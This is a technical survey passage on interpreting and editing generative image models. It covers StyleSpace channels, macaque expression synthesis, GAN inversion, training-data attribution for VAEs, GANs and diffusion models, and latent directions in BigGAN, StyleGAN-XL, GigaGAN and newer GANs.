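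### StyleSpace: one channel at a time

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked at the style values themselves, where each coordinate affects a single channel. They generated 500,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, scored them with 40 classifiers, and computed the DCI disentanglement score for each space, along with completeness, which is high when a single coordinate controls each attribute. They compared W+ and S on separate images, so the two halves of the table have different scales:

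| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| *Separate images:* W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| *Separate images:* S | 0.63 | 0.81 |

S does better than both W and W+, but the comparison with W+ is fairer because the two spaces are about the same size. S has almost 18 times as many coordinates as W, so it is much more likely that one of them matches an attribute by luck. The gap in disentanglement is 0.09 between S and W+, and 0.21 between S and W.

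To find channels that affect one part of the face, Wu and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in a channel, on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. They kept the most responsive cells, as many as the region in question contains, and scored the overlap:

overlap score = cells in both areas / (cells in the region)²

Squaring the denominator favours small regions. If half of an ear's 20 cells overlap, the score is 10/400 = 0.025, but if half of the hair's 200 cells overlap, it is only 100/40,000 = 0.0025. A channel counts as local if the same region scores highest in most of 1,000 images, and at least twice as often as any other region.

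Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps, 1,871 (31%) passed the test for local control, and more than half of these controlled clothes or hair. The remaining 3,040 style values only adjust colour, and none was local. The share of feature-map channels that passed was 15% in a model of cars and 8% in one of bedrooms. The share for faces may be inflated because FFHQ portraits are carefully aligned, so a channel that always changed the same spot near the top of the image could pass as a hair channel.

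The controls can be very specific. Four channels for the ear separately affected its visibility, its shape and whether it had an earring. But a local channel does not always have a clear meaning. Wu and colleagues looked at the 20 most local channels for each region and judged 19 meaningful for eyebrows but only six for eyes.

They also searched for channels that control a chosen attribute, using a few example images. For each channel, they expressed its value in every example as a number of standard deviations from the average over all generated faces, then computed

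relevance = |mean deviation| / spread of the deviations

If a channel averages 2 standard deviations above the overall mean in grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5, it scores 4 (2 divided by 0.5). With a spread of 2, it scores 1, because its value varies too much among grey-haired people to indicate grey hair reliably. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, a correct channel ranked among the top five over 92% of the time with just 20 examples, when the search was limited to channels local to the relevant part of the face.

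With 1,000 examples per attribute, Wu and colleagues found at least one controlling channel for 16 of 26 attributes. Grey hair and gender each had exactly one. "Young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones" had none. Youth involves skin, hair and the shape of the face, so it makes sense that no single channel controls it and that a direction for age has to combine many.

The grey-hair channel also shows that at least some of the entanglement comes from the choice of direction. Wu and colleagues used three methods to add the same amount of grey with the same StyleGAN2 generator. InterFaceGAN also added wrinkles and GANSpace aged the rest of the face, but the single channel seemed to change only the hair. So this generator can produce grey hair without wrinkles, even if the two go together in the training photographs. As measured by classifiers for the other attributes, the single channels also had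 smaller side effects for grey hair, lipstick and gender, the three attributes Wu and colleagues compared.

### Macaque faces

These methods also work on animals, given suitable images. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate controllable pictures of Japanese and rhesus macaques for behavioural research. Most available photographs show a neutral expression, so the researchers used a second model to animate still photographs with 16 movements, such as a scream, a blink or a glance to the left. They then trained StyleGAN2 on 53,528 real and animated images.

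Each animated picture was automatically labeled with the name of its movement. Igaue and colleagues used these labels to find InterFaceGAN directions for expressions, and used information about the animals to find directions for species, sex and age. Moving along a single direction could make a new animal scream or blink. The direction for yawning failed, either because the animated yawns were poor or because a yawn doesn't follow a straight line in the latent space.

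They then ranked StyleSpace channels by how consistently they changed in expressions with an open mouth and not in others. The average of the top five channels tracked mouth opening in 20 animals left out of training, and the average of five other channels did the same for closed eyes. Changing these channels opened the mouth or closed the eyes. This is good evidence that the controls carry over to new animals, but the test pictures used the same set of movements as the training pictures. A harder test would use pictures of a macaque opening its mouth in some other way.

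### Editing a real photograph

All these edits start from a code, so editing a real photograph first requires GAN inversion. Wu and colleagues found that searching in S gave the closest reconstructions, followed by W+ and then W, but that the naturalness of the edited images followed the reverse order. Because S has 9,088 numbers to adjust, the search can match a photograph using combinations of style values that the mapping network never produces, and the generator has not learned to produce natural edits of such faces.

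As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder that gives a rough answer in S, then refined that answer with only 50 steps of optimisation instead of a few thousand. Karras and colleagues also found that StyleGAN2 became much easier to invert when they added a training penalty that makes the effect of a step in the latent space more uniform.

Neither measure helps when the model can't generate the face. Shen and colleagues saw a Progressive GAN reconstruct an East Asian person as a Western one. Igaue and colleagues' first model, trained only on still photographs, couldn't reproduce closed eyes or open mouths. Training on their animated images helped, and an extra penalty on the eye region helped further. Together with longer training, these changes cut the error around the eyes from 0.139 to 0.044, but the error over the whole image rose from 0.012 to 0.020.

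*GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines edits with StyleGAN's controls but applies them with a diffusion model, which reproduces the original photograph more faithfully. The method groups StyleSpace channels with similar effects, and a vision-language model or a person picks out the groups that look meaningful. StyleGAN2 then produces a reconstruction of a given photograph and an edited version of that reconstruction. Both contain the same inversion errors, so the difference between them isolates the edit. A trained network turns this difference into a change in the diffusion model's inner activations.

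Knowing what a channel or direction changes in an image does not explain how the network makes that change, and the same is true of Ross and colleagues' sliders. A diffusion model can produce much the same smile as a StyleGAN2 channel, even though it has no style values.

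## Tracing generated images back to training examples

A latent direction can show how a generator ages a face, but not which photographs taught it what old faces look like. Finding those photographs is the job of data attribution. Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, define the influence of a training example x on an image z as a difference between two models:

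influence = loss on z without x in training − loss on z with x in training

If leaving out x makes the model worse at z, the influence is positive and x is a proponent of z. If leaving it out makes the model better at z, x is an opponent.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Measuring influence directly takes one extra training run per example. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so at an hour per run this would take nearly seven years.

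Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, replace the retraining with a first-order approximation. One works out how the trained weights would shift if x counted slightly less in the training loss, then extends that shift in a straight line until x counts for nothing. With N training examples, the estimate is

(1/N) · ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss.

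A model with a single weight, trained to minimize squared error on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, learns their average, 3. Without the 6 it would learn 1.5, a shift of −1.5, but the influence function approximation gives −1, which is off by a third. With 3,000 numbers the error would be about 0.03%. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) finds that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has at least about as many weights as examples, which is common for neural networks.

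The Hessian is also a practical problem, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids it by following the training run. Each time training uses x, it moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(x), where η is the learning rate. This lowers the loss on z by about η∇ℓ(x)·∇ℓ(z). TracIn adds up these products over a few saved checkpoints θ_c:

TracIn(x, z) = Σ η_c ∇ℓ(x; θ_c) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_c)

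If the gradients are (2, 1) for x and (1, 3) for z, their dot product is 5, so a training step on x also improves the model on z. If the gradient for z is (−1, 0), the dot product is −2 and the step makes the model worse on z.

TracIn measures something slightly different from the influence defined above. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, both copies get a high TracIn score, but removing either one changes little because the other remains. *Under the Influence* similarly notes that leave-one-out retraining can miss the effect of a whole group of examples.

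### VAE-TracIn

Kong and Chaudhuri applied TracIn to VAEs, using the negative of the β-VAE's objective as the loss. The encoder draws a random latent code for each image, so the gradient of this loss varies between draws. They averaged it over 16 draws for each image at each of 30 checkpoints. They also tried Koh and Liang's Hessian-based version and found it inaccurate for VAEs, possibly because the calculation was numerically unstable.

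As a sanity check, they tested whether each of 128 training images was its own strongest proponent:

| VAE trained on | Training images | Images that were their own strongest proponent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 99–100% |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 50,000 | 60–61% |
| CIFAR-10, one class at a time | 5,000 | 99.8% on average |

The number of images can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST is the largest of these sets. Kong and Chaudhuri suspect that the VAE fits the full CIFAR-10 badly.

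The check is easy to pass. An image's score with itself is the squared length of its own gradient, so apart from sampling noise, only an image with a longer gradient can score higher. A program that looked up the most similar training image would pass it 100% of the time. The failures on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that a few images with very long gradients dominate the rankings.

A harder test used 90 blends of two training digits, one at 75% strength and the other at 25%. VAE-TracIn ranked the stronger digit first for up to 47% of the blends, compared with 63% for a nearest-neighbour search of another network's features. VAE-TracIn did better than the search on the fainter digit, but its median rank was still in the thousands, too low to help trace an image to its source.

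On MNIST, about 82% of the strongest proponents showed the same digit as the test image and looked much like it. About 40% of the strongest opponents also showed the same digit, usually in a different thickness or style. On CIFAR-10, the strongest proponents tended to be brighter images in similar colours, so those for an aeroplane might be vivid blue pictures. The latent codes of these strongest proponents had an average length of 7.4, compared with 5.1 for all training images.

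Kong and Chaudhuri also suggest using an image's influence on itself to find bad training data. When they mixed 1,000 images from another handwriting dataset into the MNIST digits, ranking by self-influence detected them with an area under the detection curve of 0.89 (0.5 would be chance). Removing the highest-ranked images and retraining lowered the test loss slightly, from 4.24 to between 4.17 and 4.21. Removing 1,024 images helped no more than removing 8, and they did not compare this with removing random images.

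### How a training image reaches a GAN's generator

TracIn can't be applied directly to a GAN's generator because no training photograph appears in the generator's loss, which depends on random latent codes and the discriminator. At any single step, the gradient of that loss with respect to a photograph's weight in training is therefore zero, even though the photographs affect what the generator learns.

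Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, trace the influence through the discriminator. Leaving out a photograph changes the discriminator's weights at one step, and the changed discriminator then gives the generator a different gradient at the next. If ΔG and ΔD are the accumulated changes to the two networks, their approximation updates the generator's change as

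new ΔG ≈ ΔG − η(J_GG ΔG + J_GD ΔD)

J_GG describes how the generator's gradient responds to small changes in the generator's weights, and J_GD describes how it responds to small changes in the discriminator's weights. With η = 0.1, J_GD = 2 and no earlier change to the generator, a shift of 0.01 in a discriminator weight changes a generator weight by −0.002. Repeating this calculation for each step until the end of training gives the photograph's effect on the finished generator.

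A GAN's loss is a poor measure of image quality because it depends on how good the discriminator is. Terashita and colleagues instead estimate how removing a training example would change an evaluation score such as FID. An example is harmful if removing it is expected to improve the score.

To check the estimates of each example's influence, researchers trained GANs on 10,000 examples, then retrained them without each of 200 randomly chosen examples in turn, keeping all other random choices the same. The estimated ranking of examples by influence agreed with the true ranking significantly better than chance. Agreement fell as they traced the influence further back, from one pass through the data to fifty, because each step adds approximation error.

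They then removed harmful examples from a set of 50,000 MNIST digits. The table gives the average change in FID, where a negative number is an improvement:

| How they chose the images | 5,000 removed | 25,000 removed | 45,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated influence on FID | −0.19 | −0.38 | +0.23 |
| Estimated influence on discriminator loss | −0.13 | −0.15 | +0.34 |
| Outlier detector | +0.10 | +1.09 | +6.99 |
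| Random | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Terashita and colleagues reran only the last of 20 passes, so the GAN had already trained on the removed images 19 times. Their result therefore doesn't show that half of MNIST is harmful. The harmful images were often ordinary examples of a digit that the generator produced too often. In one run they were mostly 1s, and after the removal some latent codes that had produced a 1 produced another digit. Whether an image counts as harmful depends on the balance of a particular generator's output, and another run could give a different list.

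Removing outliers made the GAN much worse, so the data cleaning that Kong and Chaudhuri propose could also do harm. The two experiments used different models and measures, but FID scores improve with variety, and unusual digits provide some of that variety.

The method requires plain stochastic gradient descent, but many GANs use the Adam optimiser. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) proposes two estimators. One follows training step by step, as this method does, and the other estimates how removing a training example would shift the balance between the generator and discriminator.

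### PXGen: anchors instead of influence

Huang, Weng and Yang (2025), in *PXGen*, explain a model by how it treats a chosen set of images, called anchors. The anchors need not come from the training data, which is useful when a company doesn't disclose that data. For a VAE, each anchor gets two scores:

- the KL term of its latent code, which is low if the code is typical of those the model samples
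- the squared error between the anchor and its reconstruction

The highest scores among the model's own generated images serve as thresholds that sort the anchors into four groups. Huang and colleagues tried this on a VAE trained only on handwritten zeros, with all ten digits as anchors. The VAE gave some other digits typical codes but reconstructed them as images that looked like zeros, which Huang and colleagues call "model delusion". It gave some 1s unusual codes but reconstructed them correctly. The groups give some indication of what the model can and can't reproduce, but they don't measure influence, since an anchor that the model never trained on can get excellent scores.

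The PXGen paper tested its scores by retraining a VAE. Using the training images as anchors, it kept only those with good scores on both measures and retrained the VAE on them. The retrained VAE's output was closer to the original model's than the output of a VAE retrained after removing the same number of images with low VAE-TracIn scores. This supports the claim that PXGen finds representative images. But a typical image of a zero may be representative because hundreds of others resemble it, in which case removing it alone would change almost nothing.

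Huang and colleagues say PXGen is at least a hundred times faster than VAE-TracIn, but give no timings. The claim is plausible, because VAE-TracIn calculates 480 gradients per training image (16 draws at each of 30 checkpoints), while PXGen runs each anchor once through the encoder and decoder. They also say PXGen works for GANs and for black-box models in general, but the scores in this experiment need an encoder, so a GAN would need inversion or different scores.

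### Diffusion models: do the predictions match retraining?

Most recent work on attributing images concerns diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise mixed into a training image. The amount of noise depends on a randomly chosen timestep. In *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the length of an image's gradient depends heavily on this timestep. They took 500 training images with almost no estimated influence on a test image and recalculated their influence at the timestep that gave the longest gradient. On average, the images moved 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. They rescale the gradients to reduce this effect, and the same remedy might help with VAE-TracIn's bright images.

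*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Hessian but approximates it layer by layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The method replaces that part with a product of two matrices that have a million entries each.

They tested the predictions with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They retrained the model on many random halves of the training set, measured the loss on a generated image each time, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. If the predictions rank four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and their actual losses rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the order, so predicted changes that are all a hundred times too small can still score 1.

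By this measure, their method beat TRAK in every setting. TRAK is an earlier approach that uses a cruder approximation of the Hessian. They also removed the 2% or 10% of training images with the highest predicted influence and retrained the model. This raised the loss on the generated images more than removing images chosen by other methods. For CIFAR-10, though, 2% is 1,000 images, so this doesn't show that the method can identify the one or two photographs that most influenced a generated image.

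The predicted sizes were less reliable. Influence functions predicted that removing some groups of images would lower the loss on a generated image, but removal nearly always raised it. The researchers also predicted changes in a bound on the image's probability more accurately when they put the ordinary training loss into the formula instead of the bound itself. This suggests that the approximation doesn't work quite as its derivation implies. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the method useful for exploring a model, but not yet for copyright disputes that depend on accurate numbers.

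### The same data, a different model

Part of the mismatch comes from retraining, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of outcomes over training runs that include it and the distribution over runs that don't.

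Suppose that leaving a photograph out of training raises the loss on some image by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Comparing one run with another would not reveal the difference. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.0005 would take 20,000 runs with the photograph and 20,000 without. Earlier researchers had concluded that influence functions fail to predict the effect of removing single examples, but the 2025 study argues that one should expect a low correlation when the effect is so small relative to the noise.

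Removing a training example can also change how much a model's predictions vary from run to run. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely shifted it but made the predictions vary much more. The researchers then used influence functions to find MNIST examples whose removal would make a network's output more consistent, and retraining confirmed the effect.

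Another approach is to hold the randomness fixed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) computes the exact first-order influence through a single training run, then checks it by retraining with the data in the same order, much as Terashita and colleagues did for GANs. The result applies to one particular model, which may be what matters if that model's output is in dispute. It doesn't show whether another run on the same data would have depended on the same photographs.

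### Size and breadth of the training set

A single example usually matters less in a larger training set. In the one-weight model above, removing a number that is 3 above the average shifts the weight by 1.5 when there are three numbers, and by about a millionth when there are three million. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that every attribution method it tested on image classifiers agreed better with retraining when there were fewer candidate examples.

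In the 2024 study, once the training set was large enough, the probability that a diffusion model would generate a particular image hardly depended on which half of the data the researchers removed. They relate this to earlier work in which two models trained on separate sets of images produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In such a case, no single photograph is responsible for the output in the counterfactual sense, however closely it resembles it.

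In these retraining tests of diffusion models, the largest training set with a stated size is CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images. The VAE that Kong and Chaudhuri retrained used slightly more, about 61,000 handwritten characters. *GUDA* (2026), which estimates the influence of whole groups, also used CIFAR-10. It then fine-tuned a larger model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on 60 artistic styles and evaluated 16 of them, but this test covers only the fine-tuning images, not the much larger original training set. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) retrained text-to-image models without the images that each method ranked highest (500 in one comparison), so the largest training set used in the diffusion tests may have exceeded 50,000 images. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) ranked 26,500 candidate images but did not check the ranking by retraining, partly because of the computation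 required.

Attribution for video has the same restriction. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) rank only the clips used for fine-tuning, because the original training data are inaccessible. Fine-tuning on the 10% of clips ranked highest for motion matched or beat fine-tuning on all of them. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing fine-tuning data, but it doesn't trace a generated movement back to the original training data.

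The breadth of the training data may affect attribution differently from the number of examples. Kong and Chaudhuri also derived influence for a much simpler generative model, a mixture of well-separated clusters. In this model, an example's influence on an image in its own cluster shrinks as that cluster grows, not as the whole dataset grows. For example, one dataset might contain a million faces, and another a million images divided equally among a thousand kinds of object. If each kind forms one cluster, an example in the broader dataset has roughly a thousand times more influence on images of its own kind than a face has in the narrower one. So for a fixed number of examples, broader data would make attribution easier in this model.

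Neural networks use some of the same features for different kinds of object, which probably weakens the effect. VAE-TracIn did worse on all of CIFAR-10 than on single classes, but the full set was also ten times larger, and the VAE fitted it poorly. A fair test would be to train the same architecture once on images from one class and once on the same number of images from ten classes, then compare the LDS of the two models.

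## GANs trained on a thousand categories or on captioned web images

Most of the GANs discussed so far learned to generate one kind of image, such as faces, churches or handwritten digits. Researchers have also trained GANs on ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand categories from goldfinches to volcanoes, and on captioned images from the web. If broad training data make a generator harder to explain, the tools that work on face models should do worse on these GANs.

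### A category label beside the latent code

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN, whose generator receives a category label as well as a latent code. The label selects a learned vector c. BigGAN cuts the latent code into chunks, one for each resolution at which the generator works, and joins each chunk z to c. Each layer then computes a gain for every channel:

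gain = Az + Bc + constant

It computes a bias in the same way, then multiplies the channel's normalised activation by the gain and adds the bias. A deeper version, BigGAN-deep, uses the whole latent code at every resolution.

Because the formula adds the two contributions, a step along a latent direction changes the gain by the same amount in every category. The effect on the picture can still differ, because the activation that the gain multiplies depends on the category. If a step raises one gain by 0.5, the channel's output rises by 1 where its activation is 2 and doesn't change where its activation is 0. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction has the same meaning in all thousand categories, so researchers have to check this on images.

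The label also lets the user choose a category by name, without searching for a latent direction that turns a dog into a teapot. The latent code only has to cover what varies within a category.

### Directions for zoom, shift and brightness

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, looked for BigGAN directions that imitate simple edits. For each edit they searched for the vector w that minimises

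E‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

where α is the size of the edit. To zoom in, the edit crops the centre of the generated picture and enlarges it. To zoom out, it shrinks the picture, and the loss ignores the empty border, so the generator is free to fill it. Jahanian and colleagues learned each w from 20,000 latent codes and used the same w for every category.

The directions worked, and the new parts of the picture usually suited the scene. Moving a daisy down added sky above it, and moving it up added grass below. Changing the brightness turned day into night.

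Each direction also had a limit. A Persian cat stopped growing at some point when zooming in, and looked unrealistic after too much zooming out. A pizza did not rotate at all. Over many images, the most common position of the object's centre moved from the middle to between 0.3 and 0.7 of the width or height. Vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels sharply raised FID, and zooming by more than a factor of eight also made the images less realistic.

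The same direction could have different effects in different categories. A direction for redness recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow. A colour direction turned red sports cars blue but did not recolour fire engines. Increasing the brightness made an erupting volcano dormant, while the Alps only changed between night and day.

### How reach depends on variety in the photographs

Nearly all fire engines in the training photographs are red, while sports cars come in many colours. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that this kind of variety determines how far a direction can change a category. To test this, they sampled 100 categories and measured two quantities for each property:

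- the standard deviation of the property in the category's training photographs
- the difference between its average in 200 images moved one way along the direction and its average in 200 images moved the other way

They measured brightness from the pixels and used an object detector to measure position and size. If objects fill 70% of the picture on average after zooming in and 30% after zooming out, the second quantity is 0.4. The step size was the same for all categories and small enough to keep the FID below 22.

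They repeated the test with curved paths, for which a small network chooses each step based on the current latent code. The correlations between the two quantities were:

| Property | Straight direction | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical position | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Size (zoom) | 0.37 | 0.60 |

All the correlations are positive, but with straight directions, variety accounts for only about 35% of the differences between categories in brightness and 8% in horizontal position. Curved paths gave higher correlations for position and size, but the images looked less realistic.

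Some correlation is expected because every category in a GAN draws its latent codes from the same distribution, so the generator must map the same latent space to a wide range of laptop sizes and a narrow range of robin sizes. Suppose size depends only on position along one direction, and its standard deviation is 0.20 for laptops and 0.05 for robins. Moving from two standard deviations below the mean to two above then changes the average size by 0.80 for laptops and 0.20 for robins. In the real model, other directions also affect size, which weakens the correlation.

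Categories differ in many ways besides variety, so comparing them can't show that variety causes the greater reach. Jahanian and colleagues therefore also changed the training data. They trained a small GAN on handwritten digits, with and without zoomed, shifted or rotated copies. With the copies, directions in the latent space reproduced these edits more accurately, and the digits kept their shape over larger changes. Training the generator and the direction together reduced the error further. But none of this worked on CIFAR-10, so the causal evidence comes only from digits.

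The variety in the training data doesn't strictly limit what a GAN can produce either. A StyleGAN trained on faces could produce green faces, although its training photographs contained none. StyleGAN generally changed colour without affecting the rest of the picture, but it was worse than BigGAN at preserving an object's shape during shifts and zooms, so the architecture evidently matters as well as the data.

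### Which directions hold across categories

Härkönen and colleagues had to adapt GANSpace for BigGAN because BigGAN has no intermediate code w. They held the category fixed, ran PCA on the output of the generator's first linear layer, and used regression to find the matching directions in the latent space. In the cases they tested, the components were identical across categories.

This result follows from the method, because the layer's output is Az plus a term that depends only on the category. With the category fixed, that term is a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change the directions in which the output varies. PCA must therefore find the same components for every category, regardless of how they affect the picture.

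The components' effects on the picture are more informative. Component 6 zoomed the picture in every category that Härkönen and colleagues tried. The effects of later components could vary by category. For example, one that made the picture bluer produced winter in some categories and night in others. Some components also had side effects, such as opening a dog's mouth, which often happened when a component rotated the dog. Härkönen and colleagues judged these effects by looking at examples.

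Other methods gave similar results. *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) found a small set of BigGAN directions for position and scale. *LatentCLR* (2021) learned 32 directions from a single category, a songbird called the bulbul, and applied them to other categories, where they zoomed in on a trench coat, rotated a goose, made a castle greener and removed the background from a teapot. Participants in a user study found 82% of the 32 directions meaningful, but *LatentCLR* judged the transfer between categories by eye. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) reports that directions found on golden retrievers, including one that opens the mouth, also work for other categories.

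*Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021) used a stricter test, in which online workers had to recognise changes to BigGAN's images of lakes and barns by choosing between given answers. For most concepts, they picked the correct change more often than chance. This shows that the directions work for different latent codes, but only within these two categories.

Voynov and Babenko provide the best evidence that a direction can keep its meaning across many categories. They found a BigGAN direction that turns the background white and leaves the main object unchanged. They applied it to images from about 250 categories, labelled the white pixels as background, and trained a second network on the results to find the main object in an image. On real photographs, the network's output differed from the correct mask by an average of 0.099 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which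 was competitive with other methods that used only category labels. The network would be unlikely to perform this well if the direction removed backgrounds in only a few categories. The results don't rule out failures in some categories, because Voynov and Babenko discarded images in which the object seemed to cover less than 5% or more than half of the picture.

### Were BigGAN's directions easier to interpret than those for faces?

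Voynov and Babenko asked the same eleven people to judge directions in BigGAN and in the Progressive GAN trained on faces:

| Directions | Faces, judged interpretable | BigGAN, judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29% | 19% |
| Latent coordinates | 22% | 66% |
| Learned | 30% | 69% |

The 66% for BigGAN's plain coordinates suggests another reason why the model with the broader data appears much easier to interpret. Each coordinate belongs to a single chunk of the latent code and so enters at a single resolution, while a random direction affects all the chunks at once. The kinds of change fit this explanation. Of the coordinates that people found interpretable, 83% changed colour or texture, while 84% of the interpretable random directions changed geometry, all of them zooms.

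The 69% also depends on how many directions the method looks for. People judged 83 of 120 directions interpretable (69%) and 68 of 90 (76%). When the method looked for 15 or 30 directions, the share was only 30%, the same as for the 200 directions on faces. Larger sets also tend to contain duplicates, and each duplicate is counted separately.

Nor did anyone ask the assessors whether a direction kept its meaning in another category.

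### StyleGAN-XL

BigGAN's latent space is less convenient for editing than StyleGAN's, but training StyleGAN on ImageNet without modification gives poor images. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, made it work with several changes. They cut the latent code from 512 numbers to 64, citing an estimate that ImageNet images vary along only about 40 dimensions, but kept the intermediate code w at 512. They also started from category vectors taken from an image classifier, built the discriminators on networks that could already recognise objects, and tripled the size of the generator.

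When inversion was tested on ImageNet photographs not used for training, StyleGAN-XL reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.5 decibels, compared with 10.8 for BigGAN. These figures correspond to typical pixel errors of about 21% and 29% of the full brightness range, so even StyleGAN-XL's error is large. The FID between the reconstructions and the photographs was also better for StyleGAN-XL, at 21.7 compared with 47.5.

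Sauer and colleagues could reproduce photographs almost exactly with pivotal tuning, which finds the best latent code for each photograph and then adjusts the generator's weights to improve the match. This is useful for editing but less so for explanation, because the edited picture comes from a slightly different generator.

The example pictures show smooth transitions between categories, as well as edits made with GANSpace directions or guided by short phrases such as "no stripes" or "big eyes". Mixing the styles of two images worked best for similar, well-aligned objects, but it also worked to some extent for distant categories.

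Sauer and colleagues also report that StyleGAN-XL is harder to edit through w than StyleGAN2. They attribute this to its StyleGAN3 layers, whose design had already reduced control in order to handle moving objects better. Edits to the style values worked better than edits to w. The clear loss of control in StyleGAN-XL may therefore come from its architecture rather than its broader training data.

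### GigaGAN

Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, replaced the category label with a caption. They trained their model, GigaGAN, on two very large collections of captioned web images. GigaGAN has a billion parameters, 36 times as many as StyleGAN2.

The caption reaches the generator by two routes. The mapping network combines a summary of the whole text with the latent code to produce the style code w. The individual words also go directly to the generator's layers through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on particular words. Editing w does not change this second route.

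GigaGAN also uses w in a new way. In StyleGAN2, a style value scales a channel of a fixed convolution filter. Each GigaGAN layer has a bank of filters Kᵢ and mixes them according to w:

K = Σ Kᵢ · softmax(Ww + b)ᵢ

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the effect of a step in w depends on the starting scores. If two filters have equal scores, raising the first score by 1 raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.73. If the first score starts 4 higher than the second, the same increase raises its weight only from 0.982 to 0.993. A direction in w could therefore have a strong effect with one caption and almost none with another.

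Kang and colleagues show that several familiar operations still work, at least in the examples they print. They generated toy cars from one prompt and combined the coarse style of one car with the fine style of another. They also blended the text and style codes of four prompts, using the same latent code, and got a smooth grid of images with similar layouts. When they generated a cube on a table and then gave the second half of the layers a prompt for a crochet texture, the cube's surface changed but its position didn't.

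The GigaGAN paper suggests that StyleGAN's editing methods can transfer to its model, but does not test this. Its examples show how changing the prompt changes the picture, which is easier to establish than the meaning of an unlabelled direction in w.

### Tests that are still missing

Researchers do not seem to have evaluated StyleGAN-XL or GigaGAN with the main quantitative tests used on narrower models. These include Shen and colleagues' measurements of side effects, the StyleSpace scores for single channels, Bau and colleagues' experiments with switching off units, and Ross and colleagues' slider task.

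Some of these tests would be harder to set up for broad data, because teapots and volcanoes have no shared set of attributes like glasses and age, which apply to nearly every face. One could start with properties that most pictures have, such as size, position and brightness, and measure how much the direction for each property changes the other properties in every category. The background-removal direction would also be easy to check one category at a time.

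### GANs of 2025 and 2026

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trained a newer GAN, GAT, on ImageNet. GAT uses transformer blocks instead of convolutional layers and produces a compressed picture, which a pretrained VAE's decoder turns into pixels. Its FID of 2.18 was the best they found among one-step generators. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, reached 1.94 with a very deep adversarially trained model. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) has since reported 1.29 for a one-step generator.

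Hyun and colleagues applied GANSpace to GAT and found that the two largest components produced a smooth zoom. They also edited images with text prompts. As with StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN, the evidence consists of example pictures.

They did run one quantitative intervention, removing one transformer block at a time and measuring how much 10,000 images changed. In the basic version of the model, removing an early block made little difference. The activations in these blocks were also almost the same for different latent codes of the same category, so the code had little effect on the first part of the network.

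To correct this, Hyun and colleagues took an image at each of four depths in the generator, added the most noise to the earliest, and had the discriminator evaluate all four. Influence was then greatest in the early blocks and declined towards the end of the network, except for a rise at the last block. Kang and colleagues had also seen inactive early layers in GigaGAN, and noted the same in StyleGAN2 as it grows. A search for meaningful units could therefore find none in a layer because training left it inactive.

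### Separating breadth from the other changes

The fairest evidence about variety comes from Jahanian and colleagues' comparison of categories within BigGAN, because all the categories share the same network and training. It suggests that more varied photographs make a direction more effective. If variety made a model harder to control, one would expect the opposite. But the comparison only covers variety within a category, so it doesn't show what happens when the number of categories rises from one to a thousand.

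BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL differ from a face model in the number of categories, but also in architecture, latent code size and use of labels. GigaGAN adds captions and a much larger network. Good or bad results on any of these models could come from these other differences rather than from the number of categories.

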